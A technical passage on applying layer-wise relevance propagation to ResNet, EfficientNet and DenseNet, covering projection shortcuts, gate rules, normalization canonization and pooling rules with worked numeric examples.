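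### Projection shortcuts

When a block changes the shape of its input, the skip path applies a projection, which is a 1 × 1 convolution followed by batch normalization. ResNet-50 has four of these projection skips, one at the start of each stage, and twelve identity skips.

Ordinary LRP can handle projection shortcuts once the addition has become a layer, contrary to what Otsuki and colleagues claim. The shortcut's normalization merges into its convolution like any other, and the original LRP rules cover the resulting weighted sum.

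For example, suppose the shortcut reads two channels with values 2 and 1, each with weight 1, and the block outputs −2. The shortcut outputs 3, and the sum is 1. If the sum's relevance is 1, the signed ratio assigns 3 to the shortcut, which LRP-0 divides into 2 and 1. The absolute ratio assigns 0.6 to the shortcut, which z-plus divides into 0.4 and 0.2. Both steps conserve relevance.

Binder's code handles projection shortcuts without any special treatment. It merges each convolution in the network, including those in the shortcuts, with the normalization that follows it, and gives the merged layer a rule. Nyiri and Gibaru also treat the shortcut as a convolution. A program that left the addition implicit would fail on projection shortcuts and identity skips for the same reason.

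### The grid pattern in ResNet-50 heatmaps

Three of the four projection shortcuts produce a regular grid of dots in the heatmap, often called a checkerboard pattern. Their 1 × 1 convolutions have a stride of 2, so they read only one position in each 2 × 2 cell of the feature map. In the backward pass, all the relevance that enters these shortcuts lands on those positions.

The block's own layers, by contrast, spread relevance over every position. To see the combined effect, suppose each output position has a relevance of 1, the equal split sends half to the shortcut, and a 3 × 3 convolution with a stride of 2 shares the other half evenly over its window. Away from the borders, each 2 × 2 cell of the input then receives

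$$\begin{pmatrix}0.56 & 0.11\\ 0.11 & 0.22\end{pmatrix}.$$

The position the shortcut reads gets five times as much relevance as the positions next to it, although nothing in the image distinguishes them.

The pattern becomes sparser with each of the three strided shortcuts. For a 224 × 224 pixel image, the first one reads a feature map of 56 × 56 positions. Relevance that takes all three shortcuts, and stays on identity skips between them, reaches only 49 of those 3,136 positions. They lie 32 pixels apart in the image, so the dots are easy to see.

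A participant in the Zennit discussion showed such patterns in ResNet-50 heatmaps for Pascal VOC pictures. They expected the patterns with any composite and saw no way to avoid them except to exclude the shortcuts. Excluding the shortcuts would remove the dots, but it would also leave out all the information that the network passes through them and uses. ResNet-18 should show a similar pattern because it also has strided 1 × 1 shortcuts, although the participant suggested that other models do not have the problem.

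The grid's accuracy also depends on where the network places its strides. According to a comment in Binder's code, torchvision puts the stride in the block's 3 × 3 convolution, while the original ResNet-50 puts it in the first 1 × 1 convolution. In the original design, both branches use the same quarter of the positions. The other three quarters don't affect the output, so their zero relevance in the grid is correct. In torchvision's version, the block's layers use every position, so the grid exaggerates the importance of the positions that the shortcut also uses, particularly if the split gives the shortcut a large share.

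Summing relevance over 32 × 32 pixel cells would hide the grid, but the result would be as coarse as the last feature map.

### Rescaling whole branches

The splits above treat each neuron separately. Other methods, such as Nyiri and Gibaru's Relative LRP, let relevance flow through both branches and then rescale each branch as a whole.

Relative LRP drops the denominator that causes trouble in LRP-0. Neuron $i$ receives

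$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{1}{M_j}\, w_{ij}\,a_i\,R_j$$

from neuron $j$, where $M_j$ is the number of inputs to $j$. This avoids division by small numbers, but the total relevance changes at each layer. A residual path with three convolutions then ends up on a different scale from an identity skip, which passes relevance on unchanged. Nyiri and Gibaru show that simply adding the two produces artifacts in the heatmap.

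Their remedy is a normalized sum. Write $S_i$ and $B_i$ for the relevance that the skip path and the block deliver at position $i$ of the block's input, and $S^{\text{out}}$ and $B^{\text{out}}$ for the relevance at the output end of the same paths. Then

$$R_i = S_i\,\frac{\sum S^{\text{out}}}{\sum S} + B_i\,\frac{\sum B^{\text{out}}}{\sum B},$$

where each sum runs over the whole layer. If both paths start with a total of 10, and the block's layers shrink their share to 0.02, the second factor is 500. Each path then delivers 10. When both paths start from a copy of the output's relevance, as the treatment of identity skips suggests, the normalized sum works like an equal split between the branch totals, apart from a constant factor of 2.

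The factors bring back the division that the method was meant to avoid, an exception Nyiri and Gibaru acknowledge. If the positive and negative relevance in a branch nearly cancel, $\sum B$ is close to zero and the factor becomes very large. If $\sum B$ and $\sum B^{\text{out}}$ have opposite signs, the factor is negative and reverses every sign in the branch. The normalization also cannot remove the grid from strided shortcuts, because it only multiplies the relevance by a constant.

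Nyiri and Gibaru describe their method as conserving relevance up to a constant factor, but the factor differs between neurons. Without a bias, neuron $j$ passes on a total of $a_j R_j / M_j$. If two neurons have the same relevance and the same number of inputs, one with an activation of 10 passes on ten times as much as one with an activation of 1. The method gives more weight to strongly active neurons than LRP does.

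Relative LRP was tested on 2,000 images from a synthetic version of ImageNet by keeping the most relevant pixels and blacking out the rest. ResNet-50 classified more images correctly from the pixels that Relative LRP selected than from those that alpha-beta rules selected. The comparison left out the epsilon and gamma rules because they had failed on this network. It changed the rule in every layer as well as the treatment of the sums, so it does not measure what the normalized sum contributes on its own.

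The machine learning library Towhee uses a related idea in its port of Hila Chefer's relevance layers for transformers. At an addition, these layers first split relevance by the signed ratio, then rescale each branch so that its total matches the branch's share of the absolute totals. For a single neuron with terms 3 and −2, this gives 0.6 and 0.4, the same as the absolute ratio.

With several neurons, the result can differ. If we add a second neuron with terms 1 and 1 and a relevance of 2, the signed ratio gives the two neurons 3 and 1 on the skip path, a total of 4, and −2 and 1 in the block, a total of −1. The relevance to distribute is 3, so the skip path should get $\tfrac{4}{5}\cdot 3 = 2.4$ and the block 0.6. To turn −1 into 0.6, we have to multiply the block's values by −0.6, which gives 1.2 and −0.6. The second neuron then has negative relevance in the block, even though the block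 raised its output. Splitting each neuron's relevance by the absolute ratio avoids this sign reversal.

### Gates in EfficientNet

EfficientNet also adds skip connections, but only where the shapes already match. It has no projection shortcuts, so its skip connections cannot produce the grid pattern. The obstacle in its blocks is the squeeze-and-excitation gate, which multiplies each channel by a factor $g$:

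$$y = g\,x .$$

If the signal $x$ is 4, the gate is 0.25 and the output's relevance is 1, the rule of Pahde and colleagues assigns a relevance of 1 to the signal and 0 to the gate.

As with the addition, a program has to apply this rule explicitly. A program that carries relevance through PyTorch's gradients and leaves the product alone multiplies the relevance by the derivative with respect to each factor, so the signal would get 0.25 and the gate 4, for a total of 4.25. If the program treats the gate as a constant, the signal still gets only 0.25, so the multiplication needs pass-through as well. In a program that computes the gradient times the input, treating the gate as a constant is enough, since $x \cdot g = y$.

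The rule avoids blurring the heatmap by sending no relevance to the gate. The gate depends on an average over the entire feature map, so any relevance sent to it would spread over the whole image. The rule also fits z-plus and LRP-0, because a positive gate, like a positive batch normalization scale, leaves the proportions of a neuron's contributions unchanged.

This rule leaves out of the explanation whatever raised or lowered the gate. Suppose a channel responds to boats, and water elsewhere in the picture raises its gate from 0.25 to 0.75. The channel's output triples because of the water, but the rule gives the water no relevance for this. If a network relies on the background through its gates, the heatmap will not show that influence.

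An equal split, with 0.5 for the signal and 0.5 for the gate, would include that influence but also cause the blurring. It would also attribute half of every output to the gate, even in a channel whose gate hardly varies between images. Giving everything to the signal and freezing the denominator of layer normalization are both rules for the backward pass, not canonization.

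## DenseNets: normalization before the activation, and concatenated skip connections

Skip connections in DenseNets concatenate feature maps instead of adding them, so LRP does not have to split relevance across a sum. The difficulty is batch normalization, which comes before the ReLU and is applied to the outputs of many convolutions at once.

### Relevance through a concatenation

Concatenation stacks feature maps along the channel dimension without changing their values. In the backward pass, each channel of the stack already has its own relevance, so LRP only has to split the relevance at the same boundaries and return each part to the layer that produced those channels. Because a layer's output appears in the stacks of all later layers in its block, its relevance is the sum of what those layers pass back.

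Suppose a block has a one-channel input $x_0$ and two layers that each add one channel. Layer 1 computes $x_1$ from $x_0$, and layer 2 computes $x_2$ from both $x_0$ and $x_1$. The rest of the network uses all three channels and assigns relevances of 1 to $x_0$, 2 to $x_1$ and 3 to $x_2$. Layer 2 redistributes the relevance of $x_2$, for example 1 to $x_0$ and 2 to $x_1$. This raises the relevance of $x_1$ to 4, which layer 1 passes to $x_0$. The relevance of $x_0$ is then 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, which equals the relevance that entered the block. Relevance must go through layer 2 first, because layer 1 can only pass on the relevance of $x_1$ once layer 2 has added its share.

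Programs that run LRP inside PyTorch's gradient computation do this without any extra rule. PyTorch splits the gradient of a concatenation into one piece per input, and it sums the gradients that reach a value used in several places. At a ResNet addition, PyTorch's default gradient doubles the relevance. A concatenation does not require an extra Zennit canonizer, although Pahde and colleagues list DenseNets among the networks that need one to make skip connections visible.

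### Why the usual merge fails

In September 2022, a user asked on Zennit's *Issues* page whether the ready-made canonizers for VGG and ResNet would work on torchvision's DenseNet-121 (*How to add support to DenseNet from torchvision*). A developer explained that they would not. Each dense layer starts with batch normalization and ends with a convolution that has no activation after it. The skip connections link several normalization layers to several convolutions, so the usual merge is impossible. The developer wrote that LRP on DenseNet without canonizers "does not work correctly".

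Two layers that normalize the same channel with different scales are enough to prevent merging. Suppose a convolution produces a channel with weight 3, and two later layers normalize that channel with scales of 0.5 and 2. Merging would require a weight of 1.5 for the first layer and 6 for the second, but the convolution can have only one value. In the third block of DenseNet-121, which has 24 layers, the 23 later layers and the transition after the block all use the first layer's output. The last layer normalizes 992 channels from 24 different convolutions.

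In DenseNet-121, 59 of the 121 normalization layers do not have this problem. Each of the 58 dense layers has two normalizations, which PyTorch's source code calls norm1 and norm2. The norm2 layer directly follows the 1 × 1 convolution, and no other layer uses that convolution's output, so norm2 can merge backwards into the convolution as it would in a VGG. The normalization after the network's first convolution can also merge backwards. The other 62 normalization layers are the 58 norm1 layers, one in each of the three transitions, and one at the end of the network.

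An automatic search for neighbouring layers can wrongly pair the 3 × 3 convolution of one dense layer with norm1 of the next, because the convolution is registered directly before it. The convolution has 32 output channels and the normalization has at least 96, so they cannot be merged.

### Swapping the normalization and the ReLU

Pahde and colleagues instead merge these normalizations forwards, into the next convolution in the same dense layer. A ReLU lies between each normalization and its convolution, so they first move the normalization past the ReLU.

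With scale $s$, mean $\mu$ and shift $\beta$, the normalization outputs zero at one particular input,

$$z = \mu - \frac{\beta}{s},$$

where $z$ now stands for a threshold and not for a weighted sum. The whole layer can then be written as $s(x - z)$. If $s$ is positive, the output is positive when $x$ lies above $z$, and if $s$ is negative, when $x$ lies below $z$. A ReLU after the normalization therefore keeps the inputs on one side of $z$ and outputs zero for the rest.

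The same decision can be made before the normalization with a thresholded ReLU:

$$T(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } s > 0 \text{ and } x > z,\\ x & \text{if } s < 0 \text{ and } x < z,\\ z & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For a positive scale this is $\max(x, z)$, and for a negative scale it is $\min(x, z)$. An input that $T$ keeps goes through the normalization as before. An input on the wrong side becomes $z$, which the normalization turns into zero. So for every input,

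$$\text{ReLU}\big(s(x-z)\big) = s\,\big(T(x) - z\big).$$

The normalization from the earlier examples has $s = 0.5$, $\mu = 4$ and $\beta = 1.5$, so its threshold is 1. Thresholding leaves an input of 2 unchanged, and normalization then maps it to 0.5. Thresholding raises an input of 0 to 1, which normalization maps to 0. In the original order, normalization maps the input of 0 to −0.5, and the ReLU then sets this to 0.

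The normalization now sits directly before the convolution, and the forward merge applies. If the convolution has weights $u_j$ and bias $b$, the merged layer has

$$u_j' = s_j u_j, \qquad b' = b - \sum_j u_j s_j z_j ,$$

and reads $T_j(x_j)$. The concatenated stack stays as it is, since each reader applies its own thresholds to its own copy.

Pahde and colleagues describe this treatment for the normalizations in the dense blocks generally and do not single out norm2. Merging norm2 forwards into the 3 × 3 convolution would require a bias that varies across the image, because that convolution pads its input with zeros. Merging it backwards avoids this. The remaining forward merges all go into 1 × 1 convolutions or the final classifier, which have no padding, so an ordinary bias is enough everywhere. Merging norm2 forwards or backwards gives the same outputs but can give different heatmaps,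 because only the backward merge keeps an ordinary ReLU.

### A misprint for negative scales

Pahde and colleagues give the condition for negative scales as $x < -z$ in both the preprint and the published workshop paper. It should be $x < z$.

Suppose $\mu = 1$, $s = -2$ and $\beta = 2$, so $z = 1 - 2/(-2) = 2$. For an input of 1, the original layers give $-2(1-1)+2 = 2$, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The correct condition, $1 < 2$, is true, so $T$ keeps the input at 1 and the output is also 2. The printed condition, $1 < -2$, is false, so $T$ changes the input to 2 and the output becomes 0.

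With a negative threshold, the printed condition makes the opposite error and keeps some inputs that should become 0. For $\mu = -1$, $s = -2$ and $\beta = -2$, the threshold is −2. An input of 1 should become 0, but the printed condition keeps it because 1 < 2. The normalization then outputs −6, and no ReLU remains to remove the negative value.

This is probably only a misprint. In *lrp_general6.py*, by co-author Binder, the thresholded ReLU compares the input with the threshold itself when the scale is negative. Anyone who implements the paper's formula should still compare the outputs before and after canonization on a network with negative scales.

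A scale of exactly zero needs separate treatment because computing the threshold involves dividing by the scale. Such a channel outputs $\max(0, \beta)$ after the ReLU, whatever its input. Binder's code stops with an error if all the scales in a layer are zero. If only some are, the threshold becomes infinite or undefined, and the channel's output becomes NaN. The simplest fix is to add $u\max(0,\beta)$ to the next layer's bias and set the channel's merged weight to zero.

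### What a switched-off channel receives

The swap preserves the network's outputs but changes the values LRP uses. An ordinary ReLU outputs zero when it is off, so it receives no relevance from the next layer. A thresholded ReLU outputs $z$ when it is off, and the merged layer's bias cancels the contribution of that output. The consequences below follow from the LRP formulas, not from experiments.

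Suppose channel A has $s = 1$, $\mu = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, so its threshold is 1, and its weight in the next convolution is 2. Channel B has $s = 1$, a threshold of 0 and a weight of 1. Their inputs are 0 and 3. In the original network, A outputs 0 and B contributes 3, so the output is 3. After the swap and merge, A outputs 1 and contributes 2, B contributes 3, and the bias is −2, so the output is again 3. The neuron's relevance is also 3.

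| Network and rule | A (switched off) | B | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original convolution, LRP-0 or z-plus | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Merged convolution, LRP-0 | 2 | 3 | −2 |
| Merged convolution, z-plus | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0 |

With LRP-0, B's relevance is correct, but A receives 2 units that the bias offsets. With z-plus, the negative bias drops out of the denominator, and 40% of the relevance shifts from B to A. A should receive none, since any input below 1 would give the same output.

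Channels whose input is just above the threshold also gain relevance. If A's input were 1.1, A would contribute 0.2 to an output of 3.2. Z-plus assigns A a relevance of 0.2 on the original convolution but 1.35 on the merged one, because the merged layer measures the input from zero rather than from the threshold.

The next step depends on the rule for the thresholded ReLU. LRP normally passes relevance through an activation function unchanged, and the comments in Binder's code suggest treating this layer the same way by default. A's 2 units of relevance then pass unchanged to the convolution that produced its input. If that input is 0.1, the sum of contributions 1 and −0.9, LRP-0 divides the 2 units into 20 and −18. After an ordinary ReLU, there is little relevance to divide when the sum is near zero, but here the relevance depends on the threshold and does not shrink with the sum. LRP-0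 on the canonized network therefore no longer equals the gradient times the input.

A program can also stop the relevance at switched-off channels, as the plain gradient does, since $T$ is flat there. For LRP-0 this restores the agreement with the gradient times the input, because B keeps its 3 units and A's 2 disappear. For z-plus, B still has only 1.8 units, and the missing 1.2 breaks conservation. A better repair for z-plus would be to leave the switched-off channels out of the denominator and remove their part of the bias for each image, which would give B all 3 units. Pahde and colleagues' composites specify rules only for convolutional and fully connected layers, so it is unclear how relevance passed through the thresholded ReLU in their experiments. If the thresholded ReLU has no rule in Zennit, it gets the plain gradient.

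Negative thresholds cause a different problem. If A's threshold were −1, it would output −1 when off, contribute −2, and add 2 to the bias. The z-plus rule drops the negative contribution, but the positive bias can absorb 40% of the relevance if it stays in the denominator. Binder's ResNet settings in *copy_resnet_wrap_poolnconv_v6.py* leave the bias out of the denominator, so B would get all 3 units.

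The derivation of z-plus also assumes that a layer's inputs are not negative, but a thresholded ReLU can output negative numbers. According to Zennit's documentation, its version of the rule allows negative inputs because it selects the positive products of input and weight. Some programs only set negative weights to zero, which gives the same result after an ordinary ReLU. If A is −1 and its weight is 2, these programs keep the contribution of −2, so the denominator is 3 − 2 = 1 and the two channels receive −6 and 9.

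The amount of relevance that leaks to silent channels in a trained DenseNet depends on its thresholds, which can be computed from the stored parameters. Pahde and colleagues found that canonized DenseNets scored higher on faithfulness and localization than unmodified ones, so the leak does not outweigh the gains from merging. But their experiments compare full canonization with none, and a version without the leak might score even higher.

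### Copying the convolutions instead

Another rewrite keeps the ordinary ReLU. A single convolution cannot absorb the separate normalizations of all the layers that use its output, but each of those layers could have its own copy of the convolution, with the layer's normalization merged backwards into it. Switched-off channels would again output zero, and no thresholds would be needed.

The copies would also handle negative scales better. Suppose a convolution's output is −2, the sum of contributions 1 and −3, and a later layer normalizes it with $s = -1$ and a threshold of 0, so the channel is on and outputs 2. After the swap and the forward merge, the minus sign sits in the later convolution. Z-plus in the earlier convolution then gives all the channel's relevance to the first input, which lowered the channel's output. In a merged copy, the contributions are −1 and 3, so z-plus gives the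 relevance to the second input, which raised the output.

Copying the convolutions makes the network larger. In a block of $n$ layers, the last convolutions of the dense layers have $n(n+1)/2$ connections to later normalizations, counting the normalization after the block, and each connection needs its own copy. DenseNet-121 has blocks of 6, 12, 24 and 16 layers, so its 58 such convolutions would become 535. The three transition convolutions would need copies as well. The thresholded ReLU is still required for the 64 channels that enter the first block, because they come out of a ReLU and max pooling, and a normalization cannot be merged backwards through those.

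The two rewrites compute the same function and remove the same normalization layers, but the z-plus rule can produce different heatmaps for them. A DenseNet therefore has more than one canonized form, and anyone reporting a heatmap from a canonized DenseNet should state which rewrite they used.

### The start and the end of the network

The first convolution of a DenseNet comes before any concatenation. Its output goes only to the normalization layer directly after it, so Pahde and colleagues merge that layer into the convolution, as in a VGG.

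The transitions between blocks also need the swap, because their normalization comes before a ReLU. *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* omits the ReLU when describing a transition in the text, but its list of ImageNet architectures defines each convolution as normalization, then ReLU, then convolution.

At the end of the network, the last normalization is followed by a ReLU, global average pooling and the classifier. Pahde and colleagues merge this chain too. After the swap, the normalization stands before the pooling, and since it applies the same scale and shift at every position, it can also move past the pooling:

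$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s\big(T(x_i) - z\big) = s\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} T(x_i) - z\Big).$$

It then merges into the weights of the classifier.

For example, suppose a channel has $s = 0.5$, a threshold of 1, and the values 3, 2, 0 and −1 at four positions. The original order gives 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.375. After the swap, the pooling layer receives 3, 2, 1 and 1, with a mean of 1.75, and $0.5\,(1.75 - 1)$ is again 0.375.

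The explanation changes, however. If the pooling layer distributes relevance in proportion to its inputs, the original network assigns 2/3 to the first position, 1/3 to the second, and nothing to the other two. In the rewritten network the shares are 3/7, 2/7, 1/7 and 1/7, so the two positions where the channel was inactive together receive 29% of its relevance. For a 224 × 224 image, the final feature map has 7 × 7 positions, and a channel that responds to one small object is inactive at most of them. A positive threshold would therefore spread relevance over the background in the first steps of the backward pass, unless the program blocks relevance at inactive positions.

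### The epsilon rule as a fallback

None of the canonizers in Zennit's documentation swaps a normalization with a ReLU. As a stopgap, the developer who answered the DenseNet question suggested leaving the network unchanged and using the epsilon rule on every batch normalization layer. The accompanying code applies this to a DenseNet-121 and a photograph of a lighthouse, with a composite that uses the gamma rule in the convolutions. Judging by eye, the developer found the results only "slightly better" than with no rule and concluded that DenseNet needs its own canonizer.

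The formulas explain part of this. With a negligible stabilizer, the epsilon rule multiplies the relevance of a normalized channel by

$$\frac{s x}{s(x-z)} = \frac{x}{x-z}.$$

If the next convolution uses LRP-0, the factor corrects that convolution's relevance shares exactly. With A's input at 1.1 and B's at 3, the convolution's contributions are 0.2 and 3, and the factors are 11 and 1. The channels receive 2.2 and 3, as they would under LRP-0 in the merged layer. A switched-off channel receives no relevance, because the ReLU after it outputs zero. For signed rules, the fallback is therefore as good as canonization, and better than a thresholded ReLU that passes relevance to switched-off channels.

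If the convolution uses z-plus, the fallback inflates relevance and can reverse its sign, as it does when the normalization follows the convolution. In this example, the channels still receive 2.2 and 3, a total of 5.2, although the neuron's relevance was only 3.2. An input of −0.5 with a threshold of −1 has a factor of −1, so a channel that raised the output would receive negative relevance. The gamma rule, which lies between LRP-0 and z-plus, has the same mismatch to a lesser degree.

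Pass-through again avoids both errors but still misplaces relevance when a scale is negative. It is the safer default for a z-plus heatmap of an unmodified DenseNet.

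## Average and max pooling

Pooling layers remain after a program has merged the normalization and made the skip connections explicit. Average pooling fits the ordinary LRP rules exactly, but max pooling does not. Published advice on max pooling conflicts, even between texts that share authors.

### Average pooling is a linear layer

An average pooling unit with a window of $n$ activations computes

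$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{n}\,a_i .$$

This is a weighted sum with the same weight for every input and no bias, so Samek and colleagues apply the rules for linear layers to it. With LRP-0 the weights cancel:

$$R_i = \frac{a_i/n}{\sum_l a_l/n}\,R = \frac{a_i}{\sum_l a_l}\,R .$$

Average pooling therefore distributes relevance in proportion to activation. A window with the values 4, 3, 1 and 0 has a mean of 2, and if the output's relevance is also 2, the inputs receive 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The z-plus and gamma rules give the same shares as long as no activation is negative, because every weight is positive and the gamma rule multiplies them all by the same factor.

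The alpha-2 beta-1 rule doubles the relevance in average pooling, as it does wherever all the contributions are positive. A composite that uses this rule in the convolutions therefore needs another one for average pooling. Zennit's LRP composites use the Norm rule, which they also use for the Sum modules in ResNets.

If average pooling has no LRP rule, an implementation based on PyTorch's gradients gives each of the $n$ inputs the same relevance, $R/n$. The total stays correct, so a conservation check does not catch the mistake. The error is most harmful in global average pooling, which averages the whole last feature map. If a channel is active at only one of the map's 49 positions, LRP-0 assigns all of the channel's relevance to that position, while the plain gradient assigns 98% of it to positions where the channel is inactive.

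In a network that ends with global average pooling and one linear classifier, such as a ResNet, LRP-0 on these two layers gives the same coarse map that Grad-CAM computes before it sets negative values to zero. Suppose the last feature map has two positions. Channel A has activations 4 and 0 and a classifier weight of 1, and channel B has activations 1 and 3 and a weight of −0.5. Both channels have a mean of 2, so the score is 2 − 1 = 1. LRP-0 assigns 2 to A and −1 to B, and the pooling layer divides these into (2, 0) and (−0.25, −0.75). Summing over the channels gives 1.75 and −0.75 at the two positions. Grad-CAM weights each channel by its average gradient, 0.5 for A and −0.25 for B, and its weighted sum of activations is also 1.75 and −0.75. Grad-CAM stops at this layer, while LRP continues down to the pixels.

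In the transitions of a DenseNet, average pooling directly follows a 1 × 1 convolution and can receive negative values. Both layers are linear, so they can merge into a single convolution with a 2 × 2 filter, a stride of 2, and a quarter of the original weight at each position. Merging them doesn't change the result of LRP-0, but it does change the result of z-plus.

For example, average pooling over a window of two positions might follow a convolution whose contributions are 3 and −1 at the first position and 1 and −2 at the second. These sum to 2 and −1, so the mean is 0.5, and we assume a relevance of 0.5. When applied to the two layers separately, z-plus ignores the second position because its sum is negative, so the input that contributed 3 receives all the relevance. In the merged layer, the contributions are 1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −1, and z-plus assigns a relevance of 0.375 to the input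 that contributed 1.5 and 0.125 to the one that contributed 0.5. The merged result is better because the contribution of 0.5 did raise the output.

### Options for max pooling

For the inputs 4, 3, 1 and 0, a max pooling unit outputs 4. The table shows how different rules divide a relevance of 4 among these inputs.

| Split | Input 4 | Input 3 | Input 1 | Input 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the winner | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
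| Generalized mean, p = 2 | 2.46 | 1.38 | 0.15 | 0 |
| In proportion to activation | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every rule in the table conserves relevance. The winner-take-all rule sends all of it to the largest input. This needs no extra code in a gradient-based program, since the derivative of a maximum is 1 for the largest input and 0 for the rest. It also matches the network's local behaviour, because small changes to the other inputs do not affect the output. However, the explanation can change abruptly. If the two largest inputs are 4 and 3.99, a tiny change in the image can move all the relevance from one to the other while barely changing the output.

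Proportional sharing treats the layer as if it were average pooling. It varies smoothly, but it assigns a relevance of 1.5 to the input of 3, even though that input could fall to zero without changing the output.

Equal sharing is the least justified option because it gives relevance even to pooling inputs that were zero. Suppose such an input came from a neuron with contributions 1 and −3, whose sum of −2 the ReLU set to 0. If the neuron receives a relevance of 1, LRP-0 divides it into −0.5 and 1.5, so the input that suppressed the neuron appears to support the prediction. Z-plus gives all the relevance to the other input, although the neuron passed nothing forward.

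The generalized mean connects these splits. Bach and colleagues introduced it for classifiers that summarize an image by pooling descriptions of many small patches. The pooled value and the matching relevance rule are

$$M_p = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_i^p\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad R_i = \frac{a_i^p}{\sum_l a_l^p}\,R .$$

At $p = 1$ the rule shares relevance in proportion to activation. As $p$ grows, the largest input receives a larger share, and in the limit it receives all the relevance. With $p = 4$, the inputs in the example receive 3.03, 0.96, 0.01 and 0. If every input in the window is zero, Bach and colleagues divide the relevance equally so that none is lost. In the limit, two inputs tied for the maximum each receive half, whereas PyTorch passes the gradient to only one of them.

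For a network that uses max pooling, only the limit $p \to \infty$ matches what the network computes. Any finite $p$ is a smoothing parameter that the user has to choose.

### Conflicting recommendations

Bach and colleagues favour giving all the relevance in max pooling to the largest input. They warn that their formula for sum pooling, which distributes relevance in proportion to activation, may weight the inputs wrongly when the classifier uses max pooling. Samek and colleagues also suggest this winner-take-all rule for convolutional networks. Zennit's documentation describes the ordinary gradient of max pooling as the intended behaviour for LRP, so Zennit's composites have no special rule for the layer.

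By default, innsight also assigns all of a max pooling window's relevance to the largest input. An optional variant treats the layer as average pooling and is meant for cases where winner-take-all produces too many zeros. According to the documentation, this variant shares relevance equally among the inputs, but LRP-0 on an average pooling layer shares it in proportion to activation. A test on a single window would show which rule a given version uses.

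Otsuki and colleagues apply the z-plus rule to max pooling because, they argue, a matrix can express the operation. For a given image, each row of that matrix has a 1 in the column of the largest input and zeros elsewhere, and applying z-plus to it gives winner-take-all. The matrix changes with the image, so it describes the backward pass rather than a fixed layer.

The theoretical argument for proportional sharing comes from *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015), which explains each neuron's relevance by comparing the actual input with a reference point where that relevance is zero. After a ReLU, no activation can be negative, so sum pooling gives zero only when every activation is zero. The reference point must therefore be all zeros, and each input's contribution is its whole activation.

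To extend this to max pooling, the paper writes the maximum as the sum multiplied by a ratio, which is 4/8 = 0.5 in the example. It treats this ratio as a constant, so the rule for sums applies unchanged. The ratio stays the same when the activations swap places or all grow by the same factor, but it changes when only one activation changes. If the 3 falls to 2, the sum falls to 7 and a constant ratio gives an output of 3.5, but the maximum is still 4. The approximation therefore leaves out the property that distinguishes max pooling from average pooling, which is that the output depends only on the largest activation.

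*Implementing Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Montavon, 2016) is a tutorial that uses proportional sharing to explain why a VGG-16 classified a photograph as a castle. It runs the network forwards with max pooling and stores the activations. In the backward pass, it replaces each max pooling layer with average pooling, recomputes that layer's output from the stored activations, and uses the result as the denominator. The same procedure can then handle both convolutions and pooling. The tutorial credits the idea to a 2019 overview of LRP that Montavon wrote with Binder, Samek and two others. Montavon also co-wrote the chapter in which Samek and colleagues suggest winner-take-all, but neither the chapter nor the tutorial compares it with proportional sharing.

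The tutorial chooses rules by depth and applies the epsilon rule to the last two of VGG-16's five pooling layers, with a stabilizer equal to a quarter of the root mean square of the layer's outputs. A window whose mean equals that root mean square passes on 80% of its relevance, while one whose mean is a tenth as large passes on 29%. The tutorial's treatment is therefore not purely proportional, because these layers also suppress weakly active regions.

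Adapting the code can cause two problems. The loop overwrites the max pooling layers in the list that the forward pass also uses, so a second forward pass from the same list gives the scores of a network with average pooling. The replacement layer also has a fixed 2 × 2 window, which suits VGG-16 but not a ResNet, whose max pooling has 3 × 3 windows and a stride of 2. Both layers produce a feature map of the same size, so the program runs without an error. But the smaller window leaves out a row and a column, and if the largest input lies there, it gets no relevance from that output.

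### A backward rule is not a rewrite

All the options above are backward rules rather than canonization, and they do not change the network's predictions. Proportional sharing, unlike winner-take-all, explains an operation that the network did not perform. The input of 3 would have supplied three eighths of the output under average pooling, but removing it would not have changed the output under max pooling.

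Showing such inputs can still be justified. If a wheel detector responds with 4 at one position and 3 at the next, the output would drop only to 3 without the stronger response. A heatmap that marks both positions shows more of the evidence in the image, though it overstates how much the network used the weaker response.

Replacing max pooling with average pooling in the forward pass changes the model. If a window has maximum 4 and mean 2, its output falls from 4 to 2, and a following ReLU neuron with weight 1 and bias −3 outputs 0 instead of 1. Scaling the averages by a constant factor cannot recover the maximum in general, because windows such as (4, 0, 0, 0) and (4, 4, 4, 4) have the same maximum but means of 1 and 4.

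### An exact rewrite and its arbitrary explanations

Max pooling does have an exact rewrite in terms of layers that LRP can handle. For two inputs,

$$\max(a, b) = \text{ReLU}(a - b) + b .$$

If $a$ is larger, the ReLU outputs $a - b$, and adding $b$ gives $a$. If $b$ is larger, the ReLU outputs zero, and the sum is $b$. This rewriting counts as canonization because it leaves only linear layers and ReLUs.

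At $a = 4$ and $b = 3$, the ReLU outputs 1 and the sum is 4. If the relevance is also 4, LRP-0 gives 1 to the ReLU and 3 to the direct path from $b$. The ReLU's input is $4 - 3$, so LRP-0 splits the ReLU's relevance of 1 into 4 for $a$ and −3 for $b$. In total, $a$ receives 4 and $b$ receives $3 - 3 = 0$. Z-plus also starts with 1 and 3 but ignores the negative contribution of $b$ to the ReLU, so the larger input $a$ receives 1 and $b$ receives 3.

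Swapping the roles of the inputs gives $\text{ReLU}(b - a) + a$, which computes the same function. The ReLU now outputs 0, and all the relevance goes along the direct path to $a$.

| Rule | ReLU(a − b) + b: a, b | ReLU(b − a) + a: a, b |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
| Gamma rule, γ = 0.25 | 2.5, 1.5 | 4, 0 |
| Gamma rule, γ = 0.5 | 2, 2 | 4, 0 |
| z-plus rule | 1, 3 | 4, 0 |

LRP-0 gives the same result whichever input the programmer writes first, and it is similarly consistent in other ReLU networks. The results of the other rules depend on this order, and neither order is more canonical.

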